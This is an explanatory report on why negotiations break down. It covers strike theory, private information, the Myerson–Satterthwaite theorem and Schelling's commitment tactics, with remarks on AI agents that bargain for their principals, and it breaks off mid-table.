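# Commitment tactics and costly breakdown in negotiations between AI agents

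## Why a strike is a puzzle

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from an agreement settle its terms. Most bargaining ends in a deal, but some breaks down, temporarily or permanently, into a strike, a lawsuit or a war. Both sides then end up worse off than they would have been under some deal available at the start. Economists have studied this problem mostly through labour strikes, and political scientists have studied much the same problem in wars. It now matters for AI systems too, because companies have begun to let them negotiate purchases and contracts, and software may be able to commit to a position in ways that people cannot.

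A strike here means any work stoppage arising from an industrial dispute, whichever side began it. This usage comes from *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in which the British economist John Hicks saw no use in separating strikes from lockouts.

### What the two sides bargain over

Suppose a firm and its workers together produce goods worth 10 a week. Without an agreement, the workers live on 4 a week from temporary jobs and the union's strike fund, and the firm clears 5 a week by selling off its inventory. These amounts are called the disagreement payoffs. They add up to 9, so an agreement would give the two sides 1 a week more in total, which is called the surplus.

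Cramton and Tracy (2003), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, define the "pie" in wage talks the same way, as the payoffs under agreement minus the payoffs during the dispute. Striking workers' income from other work, unemployment insurance, welfare and strike pay therefore affects the size of the pie as well as how long they can hold out. In the example, the workers will not accept a wage below 4 and the firm will not pay one above 5. Both prefer any wage in between to no agreement, so they are bargaining over 1 a week, not 10.

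Suppose the contract runs for 100 weeks, so the surplus is 100. The workers strike for 10 weeks, and then the two sides split the remaining 90 equally, getting 45 each. If they had agreed on the first day, they could have shared the full 100, and any division that gave the workers between 45 and 55 would have left both sides at least as well off as the strike did. The strike ends with a wage of 4.50 for 90 weeks. Both sides would have done better with any wage between 4.45 and 4.55 paid from the first day.

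The equal split plays no part in this. If the workers win the strike outright and take 60 of the 90, the firm is left with 30, and a first-day deal worth between 60 and 70 to the workers would have suited both. The room for a better deal is always as wide as the surplus that the strike destroyed. (Counting later weeks for less than earlier ones changes the figures but not the conclusion.)

A negotiation breaks down when the two sides fail to agree, for a time or for good, even though some deal would have left both better off. Many failed negotiations are not breakdowns in this sense. If the workers could earn 6 a week elsewhere and the firm could still clear 5 without them, no wage would suit both, and parting would be sensible.

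### Hicks's paradox

Hicks described wage talks with two curves. One shows the highest wage the employer would pay to avoid a strike of each length. It rises with the length of the strike until it reaches a wage at which the employer would rather close the business. The other shows how long the workers would strike rather than accept less than each wage. They would endure a shorter strike to raise their wage from 65 shillings to 70 than from 60 to 65. The wage at which the curves cross is the most that a skilful negotiator can get. If the union demands more, the employer refuses because it expects the strike to end before it costs more than conceding would. If the union demands less, the employer agrees readily, but the union's officials have won their members less than they could have.

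Two sides who both knew the curves could find the crossing point and sign without a strike. Hicks thought that striking usually got workers worse terms than talking, because an employer who raises an offer is paying to avoid the rest of the strike. After two weeks on strike, workers are less able to hold out for another five than they were at the start, so the wage they can negotiate falls. Hicks concluded that most strikes "are doubtless the result of faulty negotiation", in which the two sides act on different estimates of how long the workers can last. He allowed two exceptions. A union that never strikes may lose the ability to, so it has reason to strike occasionally to keep its threat credible. And leaders who know they have the best terms available may fail to convince their members.

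The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from the economist John Kennan, not from Hicks's book. Kennan argued that if a theory predicts when a strike will occur and how it will end, the parties can agree to that ending in advance and avoid the cost of the strike. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) reproduces the passage. Fortunato's *Cyclical Strikes and Human Capital Accumulation under Asymmetric Information* (2001) traces the name "Hicks's paradox" to a paper Kennan published in 1986.

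In the 100-week contract example, if both sides can foresee ten weeks of strike followed by a wage of 4.50, they can sign at 4.50 today and gain 5 each. If both sides knew and believed a theory that predicted strikes, they would therefore settle early and the predicted strikes would not happen.

The standard model of bargaining between fully informed parties has just this property. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982, which Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, sets out, two sides take turns to propose a division, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal by a factor δ, say to 0.9 of what it was. The side that hears a proposal will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting a round and proposing in its turn. So if a proposer can expect a share *x*, the other side must get δ*x*, and the two shares must add up to the whole:

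*x* + δ*x* = 1, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 of every 100 and the other side gets about 47. The first proposer offers this split and the other side accepts it immediately. The split depends on how much the two sides would lose by delaying, even though they never delay.

The paradox holds only if both sides know the facts that the predicted settlement depends on, can bind themselves to keep that settlement, and could get by contract anything that a strike would bring about. If any of these conditions fails, a strike can still happen. Nearly every serious theory of strikes since Hicks relaxes one of them.

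The other reply is that people make mistakes, which was mostly Hicks's own answer. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, observe that theorists tend to dismiss mistakes as trivial, although they plainly matter in practice, and that an outsider can hardly tell a strike caused by a poor estimate from one in which both sides reasoned well from different information. One family of theories from around 1980 treats mistakes as predictable. Unions and firms write procedures for the disputes that would cost them most, so strikes should be rarer where they cost more. These theories help explain how often strikes happen, but not so much why any particular one does. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, found that about one in ten large American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989 involved a strike. Mistakes could explain a rate that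 low, but it is rather high for experienced negotiators with a great deal at stake.

### The Nash demand game

The simplest model in which bargaining can fail is now called the Nash demand game. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) treats negotiation as a game in which each player acts separately, and the demand game is the part of that model later writers use most. Two players have 100 to share, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. If they add up to more, both players get nothing.

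An equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose one player demands 60 and the other 40. The first player would get less by asking for less, and would get nothing by asking for more, because the demands would then total over 100. The same is true of the second player, so 60 and 40 is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over another. Even 100 and 100 is an equilibrium, since neither player can get anything by changing their demand alone.

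Breakdown can also happen when players are unsure what the other will demand. Suppose each player randomly demands 60 with probability 1/3 and 40 otherwise. Against such an opponent, a demand of 40 always succeeds and a demand of 60 succeeds two times in three, so either brings 40 on average. No other demand does better, so this too is an equilibrium. Both players demand 60 in one game out of nine and get nothing. In four games out of nine, both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. Each player averages 40, although they could have agreed on 50 each.

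Nash added more structure to get a single answer. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) recounts the full version, in which each player first chooses a threat that takes effect if the demands clash, and the players then make their demands knowing both threats. Nash then smoothed the rule on incompatible demands and followed the equilibria of the resulting games as the smoothing shrank to zero. This picks out one division, which is an equal split when two people in the same position share a sum of money. The argument is elegant, but it is hard to see why real negotiators would be guided by it.

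People in laboratories do not reliably agree on an equal split, or on any other division. Crawford describes three experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators in which pairs of people had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline or get nothing. Each person's tickets gave them a chance at a separate prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. Between 8 and 33 per cent of the negotiations ended without agreement, depending on what the experimenters told the players. Negotiations failed most often when both players knew enough to appeal to more than one idea of fairness, or when neither could be sure what the other knew.

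Two ideas of fairness can lead to incompatible demands. Splitting the tickets equally gives each player 50. Equalising expected winnings gives 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize and 20 to the player with the $20 prize, which is worth $4 to each. If each player holds to the principle that favours them, they demand 80 and 50 tickets, or 130 in all, when there are only 100. Roth suggested that players randomise between two such principles, much as in the example with 60 and 40. The predicted failure rates came close to the observed ones, though Crawford reports that a later, more comprehensive experiment produced evidence against the model. The failures themselves matter more here, because the number of tickets was public, as was the fact that everyone wanted more of them, and Rubinstein's model predicts no failures under those conditions.

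### Commitment, credibility and AI agents

Because many divisions are possible, a player who can settle the other's expectations gets to choose among them. One way to do that is commitment, which means removing or penalising some of one's own later options. If a player visibly fixes a demand of 70 before the other has moved, the other can only choose between 30 and nothing. This is a commitment tactic, which the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. If both players commit to 70 at the same time, they both get nothing.

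A threat or promise is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out is either forced or worthwhile. Suppose a negotiator signs a bond to pay 30 to charity if they accept less than 70. Their threat to refuse lower offers is still not credible, because accepting 50 and paying 30 leaves them with 20, which is better than no deal. A bond of 70 would make the threat credible, because accepting less than 70 would then leave them worse off than no deal.

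In this report, AI agents are systems that make offers and accept terms without a person approving each step, either for a person or company (the principal) or on their own account. This excludes an assistant that drafts a letter for a buyer to read and send. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, already negotiate contracts, buy supplies and resolve disputes for principals.

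Affonso also had 25 such models play 38 games, including the Nash demand game. When models played against one another, their demands clustered between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. Two models at the bottom of that range would leave 36 of every 100 unclaimed, and two at the top would overshoot by 2 and get nothing. On this evidence, the models were more prone to ask for too little than to make incompatible demands. But the plain demand game gives a player no way to commit to a demand before the other moves, and a model that asks for 40 there might behave quite differently if it could commit first.

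### Candidate explanations

Chun and colleagues survey most of the explanations that economists have offered for strikes, and Cramton and Tracy list a few more. The main ones are these:

- One side has private information, such as how profitable the firm is, and a costly delay is the only convincing evidence of it.
- Both sides commit themselves to demands, and the demands turn out to be incompatible.
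- The negotiators reach a deal, and the people who must ratify it refuse.
- A side takes a loss now so that future opponents will expect it to hold out.
- A deal exists that both would like, but one side cannot bind itself to keep it (an enforcement problem).
- A strike would change which side is stronger in later negotiations, in a way that a signed contract would not.
- The game has several equilibria, and in some of them both sides expect a strike and act sensibly on that expectation.
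- Somebody misjudges: the Program on Negotiation's *Why We Strike* names overconfidence, anger at unfair treatment and reluctance to write off what a strike has already cost.

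## Private information

Private information is anything relevant to a deal that one side knows and the other cannot easily check. In wage talks, the usual example is the firm's profitability. The firm knows roughly what a stoppage would cost it, but the union has to guess, and the firm has a strong incentive to understate its profits. Since the 1980s, most economists who doubt that strikes are mistakes have started from private information, because it can lead two careful sides into a strike without either making a mistake.

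### Why a union may risk refusal

Suppose an agreement is worth somewhere between 20 and 100 to the firm, with every value in that range equally likely, and only the firm knows which. The union makes one final demand. If the firm refuses, there is no deal and neither side gains anything. A demand of *p* succeeds when the firm's gain is at least *p*, which happens with probability (100 − *p*)/80, so on average the union takes

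*p* × (100 − *p*)/80.

The union's average gain is largest when *p* is 50. A demand of 20 always succeeds but brings only 20, whereas a demand of 50 succeeds five times in eight and brings 31.25 on average. By raising its demand from 20 to 21, the union gains 1 more in nearly every case and loses 20 in about one case in 80. Each further increase succeeds less often and risks a larger loss, until at 50 the expected gain from asking for slightly more equals the expected loss.

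A firm whose gain is below 50 refuses, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. The average gain in those cases is 35, so the expected loss is about 13 out of an average surplus of 60, or 22 per cent. Whenever the firm refuses, some smaller payment would have suited both sides. The union's demand was still correct given what it knew, and it should make the same demand if it faces the same uncertainty again.

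The result depends on how uncertain the union is. If the firm's gain were spread evenly between 60 and 100, the union would ask for 60 and the firm would always accept. With an even spread, the union gains on average from risking refusal only when the lowest possible gain is less than half the highest.

Economists call this screening. The high demand sorts firms by how much they would lose from a stoppage, since those with a lot to lose pay and those with little to lose refuse.

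### The Coase property

The example assumes that the union's demand is final. But after a refusal, the union knows that the firm's gain is below 50 and would like to make a lower demand. A firm that expects this will be less willing to accept the first demand.

Suppose the union can make two demands, and the delay between them destroys a tenth of the surplus. The best it can do now is open at about 46.5 and then drop to about 42.3. A firm with a gain of 60 would wait for the second demand, because it would keep 13.5 by accepting the first and nine-tenths of 17.7, or 15.9, by waiting. Only firms with gains above about 85 accept the opening demand. Because the union can change its demand, it averages 29 instead of 31.25.

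The union does even worse if it can revise its offer more often. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its power over price if it could cut the price often enough, and later theorists proved the same for bargaining. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) states the result for bargaining in which the uninformed side makes all the offers and everyone knows that the gain is at least some positive amount. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the first offer falls towards the lowest possible gain, and the other side accepts almost at once. In the example, the union would ask for barely more than 20 and get it. Nothing would be wasted, and the firm would keep 40 of the 60 on average.

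This makes it harder to explain strikes by screening, since nothing obvious stops a union from lowering its demand the next morning. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that real delays require either an outside limit on how often the parties can make offers or a large difference in their patience. Software agents can exchange offers in milliseconds, so by this argument they should lose little through screening unless one of them can commit to not revising its demand.

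### Signalling by delay

Another family of models lets the firm signal by choosing how long to wait before it answers. In the one Cramton and Tracy use, the union opens with a demand, and firms with gains above some cut-off *m* accept it. Any other firm lets part of the contract period pass before it makes a counter-offer. The length of the wait reveals the firm's gain, and the two sides then split that gain equally, as fully informed bargainers in Rubinstein's model would if offers followed each other quickly. In the simplest case, a firm with gain *v* waits for a share 1 − *v*/*m* of the contract period.

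For gains spread evenly between 20 and 100, the formulas give a cut-off of about 75 and an opening demand of about 37.7. The table shows what three firms would keep under each of three courses of action.

| Firm's gain | Pay 37.7 at once | Wait 20% of the contract, pay 30 | Wait 47% of the contract, pay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **52.3** | 47.8 | 37.2 |
| 60 | 22.3 | **23.9** | 21.2 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 8.0 | **10.6** |

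The best course for a firm depends on its gain. A firm with a gain of 60 could imitate one with a gain of 40, but the longer strike would cost it more than the lower wage would save. So the union can believe that a firm's gain is low if the firm has endured a strike for half the contract, but not if it only says so on the first day. With these numbers, 69 per cent of negotiations start with a dispute, compared with the 37.5 per cent that fail under a single final demand. But the disputes end in agreement, and the expected loss is 16 per cent of the surplus instead of 22 per cent.

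Union officials sometimes treat the length of a strike as evidence of whether the company has more to give. *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) cites a documentary on the 1984 strike at General Motors Canada. On the fifth day, one union leader said the company might persuade him it had no more to give "after a month, but not after five days".

In the model, each side holds to its offer until the other replies, so the union cannot lower its demand while the firm stays silent. Critics object that this gives the union a power to commit that it may not have. Cramton and Tracy answer that rapid alternating offers can produce nearly the same outcome if the firm's willingness to accept an offer can depend on earlier bargaining. According to Chun and colleagues, John Kennan and Robert Wilson showed that older signalling models produce strikes of realistic length only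 if unions are implausibly impatient.

### War of attrition

In screening and signalling models, the firm's profits are private information. In a war of attrition, each side instead hides how much it loses from delay, and the first to quit gets none of the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed the model in 1974 for contests between animals. Each side chooses when to quit, and a side that loses less from delay chooses a later time because it can expect to outlast a typical opponent.

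That is much closer to how strikers experience a strike, but the all-or-nothing prize doesn't suit wage disputes, because the parties can divide wages as finely as they like. Such a prize does suit disputes over whether the firm will recognise the union. Chun and colleagues cite research suggesting that American strikes in the late nineteenth century tended to end in outright victory or defeat because most were about recognition.

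The war of attrition also has infinitely many equilibria. In one, the workers yield immediately because they are sure the firm never will, and the firm is then right never to yield. In another, the firm yields immediately because it is sure the workers never will. The theory doesn't explain how the two sides come to expect one outcome rather than the other.

How long a party can hold out is also partly its own choice. Avenancio-León, Piccolo and Pinto (2023), in *Resilience in Collective Bargaining*, find that American firms make their finances more resilient ahead of labour negotiations. Firms also adjust their finances when their workers unionise and when states pass right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that oblige workers to pay union fees. So a firm that prepares for a strike may bear some of its cost even if the strike never happens.

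### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

All these models fix a procedure for bargaining, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that under some conditions no procedure can avoid the waste. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value a good at somewhere between 0 and 100, and each knows only their own value. A sale is worthwhile if the buyer values the good more than the seller does. If both must take part willingly and nobody subsidises them, no procedure will bring about every worthwhile sale.

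One procedure would make both sides honest. The buyer pays whatever value the seller states, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer states, so neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and a third party has to supply the other 20. Fees for taking part cannot cover this shortfall, because the people who expect to gain least from a sale would stay away. Any other procedure that completes every worthwhile sale must leave each side as well off as this one does, give or take a fixed fee, so it has the same shortfall.

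Ausubel and colleagues calculate that the best possible procedure in this example completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 25, and loses 16 per cent of the possible gains. A simple game can achieve this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. The seller whose value is 40 asks for 51.7, the buyer whose value is 60 bids 48.3, and they don't trade, even though a sale would have gained them 20 between them. In about 22 per cent of all cases, both sides can tell from the two prices that they would have gained from a sale, but the rules don't let them trade. Real bargainers would be tempted to try again, and if they expected to, they would name different prices in the first place.

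The theorem applies only when the parties are unsure that any gain exists. It does not cover the union whose employer gains at least 20 from a deal, since a rule fixing the payment at 10 would get every agreement signed. The waste in that example comes from the union's attempt to get more than 20. Nor does the theorem cover a war of attrition in which both sides know what the deal is worth and hide only their costs of delay. It also assumes that the two sides' valuations are independent. When they tend to move together, full efficiency may be possible. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the waste shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of that number, but a firm and its union can bargain only with each other.

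### Strikes and holdouts in American contracts

Most of the disputes that Cramton and Tracy counted in their 1992 study were holdouts, in which workers stay on the job under the expired contract while talks continue. American labour law keeps the old terms in force until the talks reach an impasse. Of 5,002 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers, 57 per cent led to a dispute, which was a holdout in 47 per cent of negotiations, a strike in 10 per cent and a lockout in 0.4 per cent. Economists had almost entirely ignored holdouts, although they were far more common than strikes and lasted about as long, with a median of 32 days against 27 for strikes.

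Excluding contracts that the parties renegotiated early, only 12 per cent of negotiations settled before the old contract expired. On the expiry date, 15 per cent of the open negotiations settled, and 24 per cent of the rest did so the next day. Within a week the daily rate fell to about 2 per cent, and after that about 11 per cent of the remaining disputes ended each week. Half of the strikes started within two days of expiry. In their 1994 paper, Cramton and Tracy suggest that both sides have an understanding to cooperate until the contract expires. After that, the union is free to use its most effective tactic and gains nothing by waiting.

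The union's choice between a strike and a holdout depends on the old wage. During a holdout the workers still draw that wage, and they put pressure on the firm by working strictly to rule, which slows production. During a strike they live on what they can earn elsewhere, but they do the firm far more damage. In Cramton and Tracy's numerical example, scaled so that the workforce is worth 100 to the firm on average, outside earnings are 35, a strike cuts output by 25 per cent and a holdout cuts it by 6 per cent. Their formulas give the union an expected 47.1 from striking, whatever the old wage was, and the old wage plus 2.9 from holding out. The union therefore holds out if the old wage is 45, since that is worth 47.9, but strikes if inflation has reduced the old wage to 43 in real terms, since holding out is then worth only 45.9.

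By the same reasoning, strikes should become more common when unemployment falls, because strikers can find other work, and when demand for the firm's product rises. Strikes can become more common in these ways without an increase in total disputes. This fits the data, in which the share of negotiations with a dispute varied much less from year to year than the share with a strike.

The model fits the overall figures even when the union is only slightly uncertain about the firm's value. If the union knows that value to within 7 per cent either way, the model yields disputes in 52 per cent of negotiations, lasting 32 days on average. The actual figures were 57 per cent and a median of 37 days. The model also predicts that a strike that costs a hundred times as much as a holdout should last just as long, because the costlier dispute wins the firm a proportionally larger wage cut. The theories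 that treat strikes as predictable mistakes imply that the strike should be shorter.

The basic model also fits some of the data poorly. It implies that at least half of negotiations lead to disputes, but in utilities only 43 per cent did. It also implies that any given pair becomes more likely to settle as a dispute goes on, but the observed settlement rate is flat. Cramton and Tracy can fix both problems by adding a fixed cost of starting a dispute and assuming that some unions are more uncertain than others. These changes are reasonable, but with enough of them the model would fit almost any data.

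The 1994 paper statistically tests the predictions about strikes and holdouts on the same negotiations. The data support the main ones, but much more weakly after 1981. Cramton and Tracy suspect that employers had become more willing to replace strikers permanently, which made striking less attractive. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (1995), which covers more than 300 major strikes since 1980, reports that the risk of replacement was lower when labour was scarce and when the workers were more experienced. Even the successful predictions do not establish hidden profits as the cause of strikes, because an older theory, in which strikes bring down union members' inflated expectations, also implies fewer strikes when unemployment is high or real wages have been rising.

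### Do longer strikes end in lower wages?

A sharper test is whether longer strikes end in lower wages, as they should if firms endure strikes to prove that they cannot pay.

McConnell (1989), in *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information*, finds that in the United States the real wage is about 3 per cent lower after a strike of 100 days. The working-paper version, McConnell (1987), used about 3,000 contracts from 1970 to 1981 and compared the average real wage expected over each contract's life. It controlled for lasting differences between firm-and-union pairs, the general trend in wages, and recent settlements elsewhere in the industry.

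The pattern does not appear in Canada. In *Strikes and Wages*, Card (1988) started from 2,868 manufacturing contracts signed between 1964 and 1985. After also allowing for differences between bargaining pairs, he found no systematic relation between wages and the length of strikes. Cramton and Tracy report the same result from the version Card published in 1990.

The Canadian and American findings disagree less than they seem to, because the theory predicts only a small fall in wages as strikes lengthen. Card calculated that if workers dislike risk, the wage after the longest possible strike might be only 1 per cent below the wage with no strike. An effect that small would be hard to find in any data set. Changes during a dispute could also hide it. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) considers disputes that become more costly as they go on, for instance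 because inventories or strike funds run out. In such disputes wages fall more slowly at first and may even rise. Firms signalling by delay could therefore produce both the mostly flat Canadian record and the gently falling American one.

Card had other reasons to doubt the model. Disputes became more likely when an industry's selling prices rose, and workers who had done unexpectedly well under the last contract struck less over the next one. Both findings count against the simple version, in which a strike is the union's only weapon and a more profitable industry should have fewer strikes. But Cramton and Tracy's model predicts both. It predicts more strikes when prices rise, for example, because higher demand makes striking more attractive than holding out. On balance, the Canadian data are much stronger evidence against the strike-only model than against the general idea.

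Whether striking raises pay compared with not striking is a separate question, and the answer seems to vary with the setting. Rosenfeld's *Desperate measures* finds no link between strikes and higher pay in American data for 1984 to 2002. *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, by Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, covers 772 strikes between 2007 and 2023 and finds that they raised compensation by 8 per cent on average, mostly out of new state revenue. Hidden profits do not easily explain the teachers' gains, because their strikes appear to have brought in new money instead of revealing how much their employers already had.

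### Markets with recorded offers

Researchers seldom see the offers made in wage negotiations, but online marketplaces record every offer. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings. Models with full information predict that every negotiation will end in immediate agreement, but only a third of these did. Chun and colleagues cite this work and Larsen's study of wholesale used-car auctions, *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, as evidence that private information is costly both in consumer markets and in trade between businesses.

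Until 23 May 2016, buyers and sellers on eBay's German site could exchange only prices. From that day, buyers on the website could attach a message of up to 250 characters, but buyers on the mobile app still could not, which created something close to an experiment. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups across 3.3 million negotiations, 44 per cent of which ended in a sale. The success rate on the website rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the app. Only about 6 per cent of the eligible negotiations included a message, so if messages account for the whole rise, they raised the success rate of those negotiations by nearly 8 percentage points and cut their failure rate by 14 per cent.

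Standard theory gives no reason to expect this, because a message costs nothing to send and nobody can check it, so a buyer who would pay more can write the same thing as one who would not. Most models of cheap talk predict that it makes no difference or does harm. Yet the effect grew over the first four weeks and the sellers' messages became more alike, which suggests that sellers were learning what worked. In earlier laboratory experiments, too, people who could talk or write to each other captured more of the gains from trade than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows for self-interested bargainers. One likely reason is that many people dislike lying.

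Some of the 56 per cent of eBay negotiations that failed had no price that suited both sides, so it was sensible to end them. The share that were real breakdowns is unknown, because nobody outside a negotiation can see what the item was worth to either side. Wage data have the same limitation.

### Could the firm open its books?

If strikes happen because the union cannot see the firm's profits, the firm could avoid one by showing them. A firm with a gain of 40, which would otherwise sit through a strike for 47 per cent of the contract to prove its position, could open its books and settle at 20 on the first day. Every other firm below the cut-off of 75 has the same reason to disclose. The union then infers that any firm that keeps its books shut has a gain of at least 75, and it raises its demand. Firms just above 75 now do better to disclose too, and the union infers that the gains of the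 remaining firms are higher still. This continues until only the most profitable firms have nothing to gain by disclosing, and no strikes occur.

The usual reply, which Chun and colleagues set out, is that the books show accounting profit, but the bargaining depends on economic profit. Accounting profit is revenue less recorded costs. Economic profit also subtracts what the firm's money and equipment could earn in another use, which the books don't record. The books also can't establish what will happen next year. New York City's pay talks in 1990 involved a dispute over forecasts. One union leader complained that every year under Mayor Koch, the city had predicted a deficit and then run a surplus.

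Chun and colleagues are not sure that the uncertainty left after a firm opens its books is large enough to cause strikes, since a union can pool what its members see of the business every day. In Cramton and Tracy's model, an error of 7 per cent either way is enough to produce disputes in half of all negotiations, and an honest set of accounts may well leave a union that unsure of what a firm could pay over the next three years. But this result depends partly on the assumption that starting a dispute costs nothing. Cramton and Tracy also add a fixed cost of starting one, to account for industries with few disputes. With that cost, opening the books could be enough to prevent a dispute where the remaining uncertainty is small.

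## Binding oneself to a demand

Suppose the firm did open its books, and both sides knew that an agreement was worth 100 to them together. They would still have to divide the 100. Either side would rather take 1 than nothing, and each knows this about the other. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that such talks have no natural stopping place, because at any division at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it.

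### Giving up the freedom to retreat

On Schelling's account, bargaining ends when one side concedes because it thinks the other won't. Each side's share therefore depends on which offers the other believes it would refuse. Announcing a minimum is not credible by itself, but a negotiator who cannot accept less can make the minimum credible just by demonstrating that constraint.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the most they will pay, which is false. Schelling suggests that the buyer "make it true" by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Like the bond of 70 in the earlier example, the forfeit makes any higher price cost the buyer more than the deal is worth, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

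Some apparent strengths are therefore weaknesses in bargaining. An opponent can push a negotiator with authority to accept any terms into accepting poor ones, but can't do this to a negotiator without that authority. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

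The tactic can cause a breakdown even when only one side uses it. If the seller would refuse anything below $17,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale that both wanted. Commitment makes a demand final, so the buyer takes the same risk the union took earlier when it made a final demand of 50 without knowing what the firm would gain from a deal.

### What each method needs

Schelling names many ways to bind oneself. The main ones are below.

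| Method | Why the bargainer cannot retreat | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A bet with a third party | Accepting worse terms triggers a forfeit | Courts that enforce the bet, and a third party the other side cannot reach |
| An agent with fixed instructions | The agent has no authority to concede more | Instructions that the other side can see, and no time to change them |
| An agent with a stake of their own, such as an insurer | Giving way once would invite more claims | An opponent who knows about the other cases |
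| Reputation | A retreat would weaken the bargainer in later talks | Publicity for both the opening demand and the final terms |
| Public opinion | Voters or union members would punish a retreat | A public whose mood the other side can see |
| A principle | A retreat would discredit the principle elsewhere | A reason for the exact figure demanded |

Negotiators need a principle to back a demand because little distinguishes one number from those close to it. A union can hardly convince anyone that it will strike for exactly $2.07½ an hour and refuse $2.02¼. It has a better chance if it insists on a wage that matches the cost of living, which happens to work out to $2.07½.

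Whatever the method, the other side has to see the commitment, because a commitment nobody knows about only reduces the bargainer's flexibility. An opponent with no public of its own can therefore defend itself by pressing for secret talks, and if both sides fear a deadlock, they may agree to secrecy.

The commitment must also be hard to undo, and contracts are easier to undo than they appear. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party should therefore agree, so the bet has only added another person to the negotiation. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, so that buying them all off would cost too much, or dealing with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

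Finally, the commitment has to come before the other side's. If the seller has already committed to $19,000, the buyer's bet guarantees no sale. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so the first person to attach them to a demand wins. But if people bargain by post, two such letters may cross, leaving both writers stuck with incompatible demands. Someone who can't receive letters even has an advantage, because nobody can deter them by committing first.

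### When the cost of retreat is known

Most real commitments make retreat costly but not impossible. Abhinay Muthoo modelled this in 1996, and Dutta (2012) summarises the result in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*. In the model, both sides make demands at the same time, and both know what it would cost each side to accept less than it demanded. The cost rises with the size of the concession. The two sides reach an efficient agreement, and the one with the higher cost of retreat gets more.

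A simpler version in Dutta's thesis shows why neither side asks for too much. Two sides each demand a share of 100. If the demands add up to more than 100, each side either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves, and a side that accepts incurs a penalty of 1 for each unit it concedes. If both stick, both get nothing.

Suppose the first side demands 80, and the second side replies by asking for 50 instead of accepting 20. If the second side backed down from 50 to 20, a penalty of 30 would leave it with −10, so it will stick to its demand. If the first side backs down from 80 to 50, the same penalty still leaves it with 20, so it gives way. Because the first side's demand leaves the second side so little to fall back on, only the second side's commitment is credible.

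With these penalties, the first side can get any share between about 33 and 67 in equilibrium. If its penalty rises to 4 for every 1 conceded and the second side's stays at 1, the first side gets between 67 and 83. No surplus is lost in either case.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets the two sides make new demands after each failed round. Some equilibria now include delay, but only up to a fixed limit. The delay disappears if the two sides always abandon a plan when another available plan would suit both better, which Dutta takes to describe bargainers who know each other well. As the penalties grow very large, only one division remains possible, and it depends on how patient the sides are and on the ratio of their penalties.

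So a known cost of retreat mostly affects who gets what. It takes something more to explain a breakdown.

### When both sides try to commit

These models leave out doubt about whether a commitment will hold. Schelling remarked that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or unreliable. In 1982 Vincent Crawford built a model around this doubt. As Dutta's thesis describes it, the two sides make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns its own loss and then decides whether to back down. A bold demand is a gamble that one's own loss will turn out high and the other side's low. If both are high, neither side backs down.

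Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen sharpened the result in 2008. In their model, attempts to commit can fail, and either side may choose to wait instead. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that in the 2008 model's only equilibrium, both sides try to commit to demanding the entire surplus.

Suppose two sides have 100 to share. Before they talk, each may try to commit to taking nearly all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one side is committed, the other accepts what is left. If neither is committed, they split the 100 equally. If both are committed, they reach no deal.

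When both sides try, both succeed with probability *q*², so that is the chance of breakdown. Each side takes nearly 100 if it succeeds and the other fails, and takes 50 if both fail. On average, each gets

*q*(1 − *q*) × 100 + (1 − *q*)² × 50 = 50(1 − *q*²).

The table shows what one side expects on average in each case, treating "nearly all" as 100.

| | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
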